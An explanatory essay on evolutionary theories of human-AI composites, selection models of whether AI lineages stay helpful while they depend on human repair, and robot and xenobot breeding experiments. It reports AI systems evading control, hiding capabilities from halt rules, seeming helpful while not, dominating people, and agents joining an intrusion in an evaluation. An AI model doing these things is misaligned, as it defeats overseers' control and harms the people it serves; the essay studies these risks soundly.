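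When head office writes a franchise's manual, the branches resemble each other because each takes its form from head office, just as lathes take theirs from the design office's drawings. A repair shop's manager might instead change how the shop's AI system sets prices. If a second shop starts from a copy of that system, and a third from a copy of the second's after further changes, the second and third shops have parents and inherit their parents' modifications.

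Unlike the Coles, the people in such a firm would have children, or not, independently of the firm's reproduction. The firm would reproduce as a unit, but each new shop would hire its staff, who would not be the children of the staff at the old one. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI system's routines. This would affect who has a job, but it might not affect who has descendants. A lineage of firms could therefore evolve even if people and AI never reproduced together the way the parts of a complex cell do.

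### The position of the mitochondrion

In Rainey's account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy under the nucleus's control. He warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role". Having made the AI would not protect people from this, because once selection acts on the composite, control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information.

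Rainey and Hochberg had already suggested such a division of labour in 2025, with people supplying reproduction and energy and AI serving as the information hub. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes them on AI's possible role as "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's release, Hochberg says the change would be neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening, because the parts lost their autonomy in many earlier transitions that led to more complex and stable forms of organisation.

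This is true of the earlier transitions, but it offers people little comfort. People, presumably unlike mitochondria, mind losing control of their lives, and the stability of the larger individual would not compensate them for it. The comparison also weakens Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them. Complex cells generally need their mitochondria, and this has kept mitochondria in existence for well over a billion years, but it did not stop them from losing genes and independence.

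Rainey warns only that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees the leading position to the lineage that started the transition. He does not predict that people will lose that position or estimate how likely it is. In 2023 he called transitions between people and AI "imminently realizable", but the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that his later paper does not predict that one will happen.

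### Objections

Tools, language and culture have long shaped human evolution without merging with people into new individuals, and it isn't obvious why AI should be different. Rainey himself points out that people produce language, cannot do without it and pass it on, yet it has not changed the unit of selection. In 2023 he answered the objection by arguing that an AI system, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. That explains why the change might be quick, but not why it would be a change in individuality. In 2026 he argued instead that a tool usually stays part of the child's surroundings, whereas an inherited AI system would be part of what links parents and offspring.

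This answer is better, but it may count too many things as composites. A family farm, with its land, animals and account books, also differs from other farms, passes to the children along with the parents' improvements, and affects how many descendants the family has. Either farming families were composites too or Rainey needs a further condition. In 2023 he partly accepted the first option by allowing that the same scaffolding might work for people and objects in general. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), the editors' introduction to the journal issue containing his article, describes a stronger proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a closed human group together with its culture became a higher-level individual more than half a million years ago. It calls this whole line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue. If Andersson and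 Czárán are right, AI would be joining an individual that already exists.

Human generations are also long. Suppose one person in a hundred has a system like Ruth Cole's, everyone else has one like Tom Parry's, and a generation lasts 28 years. The ratio of Cole systems to Parry systems grows by half each generation, so the Cole systems need a little over eleven generations, or more than three hundred years, to reach half the population. Having three children instead of two is a very large advantage. With an advantage of 5 per cent, the same change would take about 2,600 years. Thirty-five human generations would take nearly a thousand years, compared with 70 days for Rogers and McConnell's 35 rounds.

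AI systems can change much faster than that. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) discusses AI systems whose components and learning rules could undergo Darwinian evolution. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN explains that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. This speed supports Rainey's claim that people could become dependent on AI quickly, because dependence could develop within one lifetime. But it also makes selection among family composites less important, because developers would replace the systems many times before selection had sorted even one generation of families. This objection is weaker for firms, which can leave a descendant in a year.

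Finally, Solé and colleagues, who include Hochberg, write that coevolution between people and AI "does not guarantee stable higher-level individuals". Earlier evolutionary transitions needed ways to align the partners' interests and suppress conflict between them. Solé and colleagues expect harmful dependence or a loss of autonomy without these. In one example they describe, someone isolated or distressed becomes closely attached to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them. The person and the system are tightly coupled, but the feedback between them amplifies mistakes and delusions instead of correcting them.

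Conflict is the more serious part of this objection. Suppose people could copy a friend's AI system as well as a parent's. A system that was delightful company and kept its users at home every evening might spread from friend to friend while its users had fewer children than other people. It would be more like an infection than a mitochondrion. Rainey's law prevents this only if it forbids copying between friends as well as requiring the copy from the parent.

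The mental side of the objection matters less to Rainey's argument. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI, from using a tool to sharing a system that maintains and revises memories of events across both partners. He considers the highest level "not established", but an evolutionary individual does not need it; Ruth's system, for example, only had to arrange childcare.

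Müller and colleagues fear a different transition, in which AI replaces or dominates people instead of merging with them. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that when people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage, the process is domestication. He and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Neither scenario would by itself produce a composite. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, but dogs and people still reproduce separately.

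Müller and colleagues want humans to keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and HUN-REN says this control must be "absolute and complete". Rainey's worst case in 2023 was a state or religious group using its control over the copying to push people towards its own goals. A central authority would stop family composites from evolving if it gave every family the same version of the AI, as the vendor's update did. If it instead gave families different versions and then copied whichever did best, it would be breeding people and AI together.

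## Mathematical models of machines that need people to reproduce

AI systems could keep needing people for a long time without ever merging with them. They would multiply as separate lineages, and people would supply something essential, such as repairs or electricity. Butler hoped that machines in this position would treat people kindly. Lo and Zhao open their preprint of 18 November 2026 with his remark and use a model of natural selection to work out when it would be true.

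Needing people to reproduce does not by itself lead machines to help them, because of a free-rider problem. Suppose one company's AI lineage spends part of its resources on public health. A healthier population builds more power stations and data centres, which every company's lineage can use. But the lineage that funded public health has less left for copying itself, so its share of the AI population shrinks. Helpful behaviour can spread only if people give something back to the particular lineages that helped them.

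### Shared failures and who repairs them

The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of some reference model. Instances with the same heritable policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Lo and Zhao put the length of a cycle at three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in each human generation.

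In a normal generation, an instance earns resources that it can use to make new instances. It can put all of them into replication, or give up a share *c* of its normal growth to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned. "Helpful" is a plainer word for the second, since the model describes only what systems do, not what they aim at. The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's instances that help.

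A shared failure occurs with probability *p* in each generation. It can affect a great many instances: OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a shared failure, an instance has descendants only if it is restored. People do some of the restoring, and a lineage may be able to do some itself.

Suppose that *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10, that people restore every instance that helped them and no others, and that no lineage can restore itself. Three lineages run for 100 generations, and a shared failure occurs in two of those generations.

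A lineage in which no instance helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. If every instance helps, people restore the whole lineage after each of the two failures, but it grows 10 per cent less than it could in each of the 98 normal generations. If a fifth of the instances help, the lineage grows only 2 per cent less than it could in each normal generation, but people restore only a fifth of it after each failure. If these last two lineages start out the same size, the one in which a fifth of the instances help ends up about 170 times as large as the other.

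Helping therefore works like insurance, and the best amount is somewhere between none and full cover. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single total loss cancels any number of good years. The winning lineage is thus the one with the highest average logarithm of growth, which may not be the one with the highest average growth.

### How much help selection favours

When restoration is the only thing people offer, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful instances is

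*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*.

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The symbols have these meanings:

- *p* is the probability of a shared failure in one AI generation.
- *c* is the share of normal growth that an instance gives up by helping.
- *s* is targeting accuracy. It runs from 0.5, where people restore at random, to 1, where they make no mistakes.
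- *r* equals 2*s* − 1. It is the chance that people restore a helpful instance minus the chance that they restore a self-directed one.
- *h*ₕ is the number of descendants that an instance gets after a failure if people restore it.
- *h*ₐ is the number that it gets from its lineage's own restoration.

Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when failures are common and falls when helping is burdensome. Leakage is the loss of that value when people mistakenly restore instances that did not help. Substitution is the loss when a lineage can restore itself and depends less on people.

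Lo and Zhao disclose that AI systems supplied derivations of several of their results, but readers can check this one by hand. A lineage with helpful share *f* grows in proportion to 1 − *fc* in a normal generation and to (1 − *s*) + *fr* + *h*ₐ/*h*ₕ in a failure. The formula gives the *f* that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these two quantities, weighted by 1 − *p* and *p* respectively.

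With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the favoured share works out as follows.

| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration | Self-restoration 5% of human | 10% of human | 20% of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restoration alone can at best provide perfect targeting and full dependence, and under those conditions only a fifth of instances help. At an accuracy of 0.95, leakage lowers that share by about 0.054, to about 0.15. If AI remains fully dependent, the share reaches zero when accuracy falls to about 0.855. At that accuracy, people still restore helpful instances nearly six times as often as the others, which most people would call good judgement.

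With perfect targeting, the share reaches zero once self-restoration is about 0.20 of human restoration. At that point, people would still provide more than four-fifths of a helpful instance's recovery. So selection might not favour any helpfulness, even if AI systems depended heavily on people and people were fairly careful about which ones they helped.

Rewards in normal times are much more powerful. People might give helpful systems extra money, data or hardware worth a share *B* of normal growth. If *rB* is at least *c*, selection favours help from every instance. In this example, a reward of 10 per cent would be enough with perfect targeting, and about 11 per cent would be enough at an accuracy of 0.95. Lo and Zhao compare the condition to Hamilton's rule, the biological principle that helping relatives spreads when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost.

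Customers already pay for useful AI in normal times, so selection today could probably favour more helpfulness than the restoration formula implies. But customers would also reward a system that served them well and harmed everyone else, so in the model's terms the targeting would be poor.

### Three ways the effect is lost

In the example with perfect targeting, a fifth of a lineage's instances each give up a tenth of their normal growth to help people, so the lineage gives up 2 per cent in total. Suppose the lineage could use the same resources to restore itself instead. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours a complete switch as soon as this yields more restoration than helping people does. The lineage still gives up 2 per cent, but people receive none of it. Because the switch is abrupt, a small improvement in self-repair technology could end all the help.

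People themselves would probably bring this about, because customers dislike outages and developers can sell a better product if it recovers without waiting for an engineer.

Dependence on people can also weaken because there are too many machines. Suppose a lineage's own restoration is worth 2 per cent of what people can do for each instance. If the AI population grows a little over tenfold while the human capacity for repair stays the same, each instance's share of human help shrinks, and self-restoration becomes worth more than 20 per cent of that share. Helpfulness then disappears, although no machine has become better at repairing itself. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human restoration. Otherwise, shared failures reduce the number of instances from time to time, and helpfulness may return.

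This argument depends on whether the restoration that people provide is scarce. Engineers' time and spare hardware run short as the number of machines grows, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao assume scarce restoration when they discuss dilution, but they assume it works like a software patch when they later model the two populations together.

People may also stop targeting, because finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes effort, and those who leave that work to others still enjoy the results. In the example, if some people target perfectly and the rest restore at random, about 71 per cent must target before selection favours any help. If the benefits reach everyone equally, people who target have fewer descendants in the model and eventually disappear. If they keep part of the benefit for themselves, they can persist, but only if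 there are enough of them to begin with.

The evolutionary version of this argument is hard to take literally, because Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as a heritable trait that spreads or dies out over human generations, and people can change their habits or pass a law much faster than that. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on heredity. Hardly anyone will investigate an AI company's conduct before renewing a subscription, because one subscription makes no difference. A public body with a budget could investigate on everyone's behalf. The model doesn't include such a body, although Lo and Zhao conclude that people need institutions of this kind.

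### Too little help for people to survive

The share of helpful instances that is best for an AI lineage may be too small for people. In the model, the human population has its own growth rate, which helpful instances raise and self-directed instances lower. Both effects grow stronger as the number of AI systems per person rises.

If these effects can grow without limit, people need the helpful share to exceed *harm*/(*harm* + *benefit*), where *harm* is how much a unit of self-directed activity reduces human growth and *benefit* is how much a unit of helpful activity increases it. If the two are equal, more than half of all instances must help. A helpful share of 0.20 is enough only if *benefit* is more than four times *harm*. If it is less, and AI can outgrow people without their restoration, the human population in the model shrinks towards zero, even if selection continues to favour some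 helpfulness.

Lo and Zhao prove, however, that under their other assumptions AI cannot drive human numbers to zero if it cannot restore itself at all. When people decline, they restore less AI, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. The smaller AI population then does less harm to people, and human numbers recover. If people stopped restoring AI altogether, the next shared failure would wipe out the AI population. With *p* = 0.02 and 50 AI generations to a human one, the chance of such a failure within a single human generation is about 64 per cent.

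This protects only against extinction. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people decline, the AI population collapses, people recover, and then the AI population starts growing again. In the equations, a population can also recover after shrinking to any fraction of its size, which real human populations cannot do.

The protection may also require AI to depend on people almost totally. Suppose that the AI population grows by half in every normal generation and that *p* is 0.02. By Lo and Zhao's formula for growth without human help, a fully self-directed lineage still grows in the long run if one instance in a hundred million survives each failure unaided. A real lineage with fewer than a hundred million copies would probably lose them all in a failure, but a very large one could keep growing with only slight independence.

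Chance also affected the outcome in Lo and Zhao's simulations, in which AI could partly restore itself and a larger human population could restore more. In one run, five shared failures in the first human generation held the AI population back. Meanwhile people multiplied, selection favoured more help, and human numbers kept rising. In another run with the same settings but only one early failure, the human population dwindled towards zero. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs. Frequent breakdowns benefit people in this model, but those who run AI systems try to prevent them.

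### What the numbers rest on

Lo and Zhao assume an effect of AI on human population growth rather than deriving it from an account of work, income or health. Population growth is also an odd measure of benefit, because birth rates have generally fallen as countries have grown richer, so a service could improve people's lives and still reduce their number. The survival results are therefore less secure than the formula for *f*, which doesn't depend on this part of the model.

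Another weakness of the formula is that it requires the instances of a lineage to fail together but act independently, since a mixed lineage survives a failure only because some of its instances helped while others didn't. Copies of one model share their weights, so they are likely to act alike as well as fail together.

Lo and Zhao work out the opposite extreme in an appendix, where all the instances of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either full help or none. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, under perfect targeting and full dependence, selection would favour help from every instance instead of a fifth of them. But even under full dependence, selection favours full help only if targeting accuracy is above about 0.994. With perfect targeting, it stops favouring full help once self-restoration exceeds about 0.6 per cent of human restoration. Real systems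 probably fall between the extremes. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the agents were neither independent nor unanimous.

The upper limit on help, *p*/*c*, also depends on how one defines a generation, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge in a footnote. If a generation lasts a year instead of six months, the chance of a shared failure within it rises from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. If helping still takes a tenth of what a system earns in that time, the limit doubles to about 0.40, even though only the definition has changed. The figure of 0.20 therefore means little unless the length of a generation is fixed and both *p* and *c* are measured over it.

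Selection may also be too slow to matter. Most of the results describe the lineage that eventually wins. In simulations that began with a mostly helpful AI population, the average share of help typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to approach the share that selection favoured. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is about 12 to 45 human generations, and the technology would change in that time.

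Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula. Lo and Zhao say they have no suitable record of past failures from which to estimate *p*. They instead drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming full dependence and no rewards. In 2.4 per cent of the draws, the favoured share of help was above the share that people need. A reward worth 20 per cent of normal growth raised this figure to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not estimates of humanity's chances. The percentages do show that rewards make a bigger difference than most changes to the other settings.

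### Dependence as a means of control

If machines behave better while they need people, people could try to keep them dependent. Decades ago, writers on artificial life worried that this dependence would end. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve. They observed that the computer viruses of the time could copy themselves but evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them. Cars evolve in a similar way when engineers change the blueprints. They called this a symbiosis in which one species modifies the genome of another to the advantage of both, and thought control over the genome might one day pass to the machines.

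They wanted people to influence artificial life early, while people could still determine its form and drives. They were most worried about self-reproducing weapons, because governments that later agreed to dismantle the weapons might be unable to.

Farmer and Belin offer no equations and do not explain why helpful machines should outcompete others, but they identify a stronger form of control than repair, which is designing the next version of a machine. A designer can remove an unhelpful trait before it competes, whereas someone who only repairs machines must rely on selection to remove it. People still have this control over most AI systems, so losing it would probably matter more than losing their role in repairs. This control also has limits. Lo and Zhao find that when people evaluate AI imperfectly, strong penalties for unhelpful systems can favour those that merely appear helpful or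 evade control.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which AI systems need people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and people use AI for tasks such as memory and prediction. The equations track the material security, trust and social legitimacy of each person and AI system, and each AI system's freedom to develop. Chakraborty proves that these quantities settle into one stable state if self-regulation, governance and penalties on conflict together outweigh the tendency of mutual benefit to reinforce itself. In simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination, weak benefits or stifled development.

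Much of this stability comes from the model's assumptions. In Chakraborty's equations, society moves steadily towards a higher total of safety, mutual benefit and other good things, minus conflict. A "coexistence equilibrium" is any state in which the quantities stop changing, whether or not people are well off in it. There are also no competing lineages, so no lineage can benefit from a healthy human population while leaving others to support it, and the model cannot be used to answer Lo and Zhao's question.

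*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats an AI's dependence on people as a source of bargaining power for them. People and AI divide a stock of resources, and the AI produces less if people get too little to keep working. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter of the stock to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that does not care about them will agree to give them that share only if it would lose more than a quarter of its output without them. The AI's capability has no direct effect, because a more capable AI gains more from cooperation but also does better alone.

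Even an AI that needs people may pay them badly. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if they failed to agree, and AI systems might by then be outbidding people for land and energy, so people could be indispensable and still poorer than before. Mohseni adds that people who supply something the AI needs gain no power from that if the AI can buy it from several competing groups. Whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, has the bargaining power, and everyone else has to hope that group treats them well. Lo and Zhao's formula raises the same concern, because it rewards AI for helping whoever does the restoring.

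People can also bargain with threats, but these will stop mattering unless the damage people can do grows as fast as what AI produces. An AI that cooperates only because of threats would also be better off if there were no people.

Biology offers some support for the idea that partners last only while they are useful. Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

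AI that no longer needed people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had, but thinks AI systems with open-ended goals would be unlikely to leave them alone, because more land and energy would always help achieve such goals. The argument relies on the assumption that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If people keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do without them, AI may continue to need them.

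Anyone who relies on AI's need for people as a means of control has to notice when that need declines. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, as well as how capable AI is. A rule that halts AI once it becomes too capable would give capable systems a reason to hide what they can do. In Lo and Zhao's model, the quantity to track is the ratio of self-restoration to human restoration. Companies could begin to estimate this ratio by recording how much of the recovery from each large outage needed a person.

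## Experiments with robots and cell clusters that reproduce with human help

Laboratory experiments make it fairly easy to see which steps of reproduction still need a person. Engineers have bred robots by mixing and altering the codes that specify their bodies, and biologists have made clusters of frog cells that sweep loose cells together into new clusters. People helped in all of these experiments, and some of their tasks would be much harder to automate than others.

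### Breeding robots

In Nitschke and Eiben's scheme, each new robot's code comes from its parents' codes. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Evolution* how to do this with existing equipment. The following procedure adds a learning stage.

1. A program mixes the codes of two parent robots at random, or makes random changes to the code of one.
2. The new code gives a body plan that may differ from those of both parents. It lists the shapes of the printed parts, the positions of ready-made parts such as motors and batteries, and the settings of the controller (the software that moves the robot).
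3. 3D printers make the printed parts, and robot arms join them to ready-made parts from a store.
4. The system installs the controller and switches the robot on.
5. The newborn learns to move.
6. The system tests it. Robots that do well get a better chance of becoming parents.

*Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) arranges these stages in a cycle called the Triangle of Life, which runs from conception through birth to fertility. The newborn has to learn because a controller that suited a four-legged parent may not suit a three-legged child. In the simulations of *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, a learning algorithm starts with the inherited controller and adjusts it. If those adjustments are written back into the robot's code, its offspring inherit what it learned, much as Ruth Cole's children inherited her AI system's habits. *Lamarckian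 Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* explores this kind of inheritance for controllers in robots whose bodies stay the same for life.

Most robot evolution happens in simulation, and early physical experiments automated only part of the process. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robots on a computer and 3D-printed the best ones, but *Toward Growing Robots* notes that people had to assemble the parts, add motors and program the robots. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes a Lego robot that found four ready-made sub-assemblies and joined them into a working copy of itself. The copy ran the same program as the original, so there was no variation for selection to act on.

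In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) bred real robots for speed. The robots were small stacks of wooden and motorised cubes. Each gene specified which cube a robot arm, the "mother robot", should add next, which way to turn it and where to glue it. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it travelled in a few seconds. A program kept the fastest designs and replaced the rest with altered or combined versions of good ones.

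There were five runs of ten generations, with ten robots in each generation, or 500 robots in all. Speeds rose in every run. In one run on soft foam, the best three robots averaged 2.8 centimetres per second in the first generation and 6.7 in the last.

After each test, people took the robot apart and cleaned off the glue. In the earlier runs, the arm could build only robots that stayed upright at every stage of assembly, and one body type eventually took over each population. In the final run, people also helped with the building by holding unstable robots steady and disabling any motor that might hit another part. New kinds of successful body were still appearing in the tenth generation. Brodbeck and colleagues had also started this run with good designs from earlier runs and made large mutations more common, so the extra help may not explain all of the variety. But the arm could not have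 built some of these robots without someone holding them up.

Despite its name, the arm was not a parent, because it passed on nothing of its own form, like a bee that carries clover pollen. The code reproduced. The experimenters had only one complete robot at a time, so they had usually taken the real parents apart before the arm built their offspring.

In Amsterdam's Robot Baby Project of 2016, by contrast, the child joined its parents in the same enclosure. The project began with two robots and produced one child, so it could not show evolution. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which Eiben and colleagues date to 2019, improved the construction step with a facility in Bristol that could build robots from inherited codes without manual assembly. Its robots also had sensors, which the Amsterdam robots lacked. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and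 evolve at least semi-autonomously within a decade.

### Frog cells that gather new clusters

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) describe in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* how frog-cell xenobots can make more of themselves without any code for doing so. "Kinematic" means that the clusters replicate by moving things around rather than by growing and dividing.

The researchers cut tissue from day-old frog embryos. In salt water, a piece from one embryo becomes a sphere of about 3,000 cells, and tiny beating hairs on its surface propel it. They put twelve spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. The cells in each pile stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop into a new swimmer over five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. No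 new clusters formed in dishes that had loose cells but no spheres, so the swimming was necessary.

Replication stopped after one generation in four trials and after two in a fifth trial. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers.

Kriegman and colleagues used a computer search to find a better shape for the first parents. The program started with 16 random shapes, simulated nine copies of each in a virtual dish and counted the generations that followed. It then replaced poor shapes with altered copies of good ones, repeating this process for 48 hours. The best shape the team could make was a C, whose opening caught loose cells. They cut it by hand with a fine heated wire and forceps. Three trials with C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, and a fungal infection ended the shortest one early. The experiment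 was small, but a difference this large from the original shape would be unlikely to arise by chance.

However, the C-shaped parents had round offspring, because frog skin cells form spheres when left alone, whatever the shape of the clusters that gathered them. The improvement therefore could not accumulate, and the later generations dwindled as before. In this respect a xenobot is more like a lathe from a factory than the machinist's copy. A new cluster also has no particular parent, since a dozen swimmers build the piles together. Trials with larger first-generation offspring lasted longer, so size may be partly inherited, but that result compares whole dishes, not individual parents.

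People also chose the largest offspring to start each new dish. Replication is an inefficient way to make xenobots, because a biologist can make twelve spheres from twelve embryos, while the 60,000 loose cells used for replication require at least twenty embryos.

In *Biological Robots* (2023), Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues answer critics of this work in separate commentaries. Some developmental biologists object that the plain spheres are a long-known type of embryonic tissue with a new name. Blackiston, who built all the clusters by hand, agrees that such tissue was already known to swim, and describes the replication as "a fragile process" that depends on careful adjustment by the investigator. He does not consider the clusters organisms. Kriegman calls them self-replicating robots.

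### Human cells, and clusters with neurons

Later experiments produced more capable clusters, but did not use earlier clusters to make them. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* introduced Anthrobots, swimming clusters that form from cultured airway cells of adult donors, with no change to the cells' DNA. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, followed 28 of them for two weeks as they developed in a gel. Sixteen never got beyond a single cell, nine formed when growing clusters merged, and three grew from one cell without merging. When the researchers dissolve the gel, a cluster turns inside out, which brings its beating hairs to the surface.

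Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, added neurons to clusters of frog cells. They kept embryonic cells apart for three hours, which turns them into neuron precursors. They then put clumps of these precursors inside a piece of frog tissue before it closed into a ball. The precursors became active neurons that reached towards the surface. These "neurobots" live for nine or ten days and, unlike neurons grown on chips, have a body that swims. The neurobots moved more than clusters without neurons, and in more complex ways.

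It is less clear how far the neurons control the movement. Boettner's *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system* reports a test with a drug that makes neurons overactive. The drug slowed the clusters that had no neurons, so it must also act on other cells. In neurobots, it made movement more complex in some cases and less complex in others.

No two neurobots had the same arrangement of neurons, partly because people built them by hand with varying amounts of tissue. Natural selection cannot build on these differences, because a neurobot's wiring disappears when the neurobot dies.

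### The steps that still need people

The two best-documented experiments divided the work as follows.

| Step | Robots of Brodbeck and colleagues | Xenobots of Kriegman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying material | People provided motorised cubes, wooden cubes and glue | People took cells from frog embryos and separated them |
| Varying the design | A program altered and combined codes | A program varied the shape of the first parents only |
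| Building offspring | A robot arm, with human help in the last run | The parents piled up cells, which then developed by themselves |
| Choosing parents | A program, using camera measurements | People picked the largest offspring |
| Preparing the next round | People dismantled and cleaned the robots | People moved the offspring and added new cells |

In the robot experiment, a better machine could probably take over the dismantling and cleaning. Supplying the material is the hard part, because it takes whole industries to make the motor, battery, radio and small processor in each motorised cube. According to Eiben and colleagues, no 3D printer in 2021 could produce a complete robot with such parts, though they expected this to change. The Bath thesis on the RepRap printer expressed more doubt about motors and electronics. Until machines can make these components, robots would still depend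 on people even if assembly were fully automatic, and whoever controls the supply could stop them from reproducing.

Xenobots depend on a supply of loose cells. Kriegman and colleagues point out that one female frog can produce thousands of eggs a day, so these cells are plentiful. An automated laboratory could keep frogs, collect embryos and separate the cells without human help, but the frogs would still do most of the reproducing.

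### Risks and responsibility when robots evolve

People who breed robots design a system that designs the robots, rather than designing each robot themselves. Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering. They think it weakens human influence over the product, because evolution works through random changes and many failures, and some of its products will be surprising.

They describe three risks. First, robots might multiply until they use up space, energy or raw materials. Second, robots might evolve in ways that are bad for people, because selection for a task does not remove harmful side effects. A robot that needs rubber might cut up car tyres. Third, robots might dominate people by being more capable and more stable, and arrange human life as a parent arranges a child's. The first two risks do not require human-level intelligence, since locusts do great damage without it.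 Domination has less to do with reproduction, because a single system that everyone relied on for decisions could have the same effect.

Their main proposal is Nitschke and Eiben's central facility, which could also limit births and test each newborn before release. Eiben and colleagues would also use computers to forecast how the robots will evolve, and give the robots values such as not wanting to reproduce outside the facility.

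Evolution could erode each of these controls. Robots might stop reporting what they do, so they should carry a data recorder like an aircraft's. Built-in values might change over generations, so inspectors would have to check that each new robot still has them. The least likely failure is that robots find a way to reproduce outside the facility, and making them depend on an ingredient that people control would reduce that danger. People might also weaken the controls by giving extra energy to robots with big eyes or endearing sounds, or by deciding not to switch them off. They might hesitate to end the robots' evolution if they came to see them as a form of life.

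Eiben and colleagues also suggest testing each new code for safety before anyone builds the robot, and destroying any code that fails. Brodbeck and colleagues used a simple check of this kind. Their program rejected designs that would topple over or were too heavy for the arm, including about 19 per cent of random changes to one-part designs and 55 per cent of changes to three-part designs. But it did not predict how a robot would move, so they had to build the robot to find out. Harmful behaviour is much harder to detect from a code than a poor centre of gravity.

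If an evolved robot injures someone, there may be a responsibility gap, where somebody ought to answer for the harm but no one is an obvious candidate. The engineers wrote the rules for mixing codes, but they did not choose the features that appeared many generations later. Eiben and colleagues turn to an account of meaningful human control by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires that the system's behaviour track human interests and be traceable to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally.

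Eiben and colleagues think a central facility and forecasts would go a long way towards meeting the tracking condition. This seems too generous, because seeing robots drift away from human interests does not stop the drift unless somebody is ready to act. The researchers admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the tracing condition. A central facility does help in a way they do not spell out, because if each birth needs approval, the person who approves it can accept responsibility beforehand, even without having designed the robot.

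### Whether the same controls would work on living material

Of the safeguards for robots, a central facility applies best to xenobots, at least for now. In the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Michael Levin argues that xenobots are easier to contain than engineered bacteria because they survive only in particular conditions, depend on people to make them and soon decay. Closing a robot facility would stop reproduction but leave existing robots at large, whereas the last xenobots would be gone about two weeks after people stopped supplying loose cells.

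This safety depends on the clusters being unable to feed themselves. Unlike motors, cells can multiply, and some Anthrobots already grow from a single cell. A cluster that could eat, grow and divide would not need an outside facility, so people could not stop it from reproducing by closing one. Biologists could make its cells dependent on an artificial nutrient, as they have done with some bacteria, which would serve as the controlled ingredient that Eiben and colleagues recommend. None of this would prevent other people from making their own clusters, which Levin recommends as cheap teaching material.

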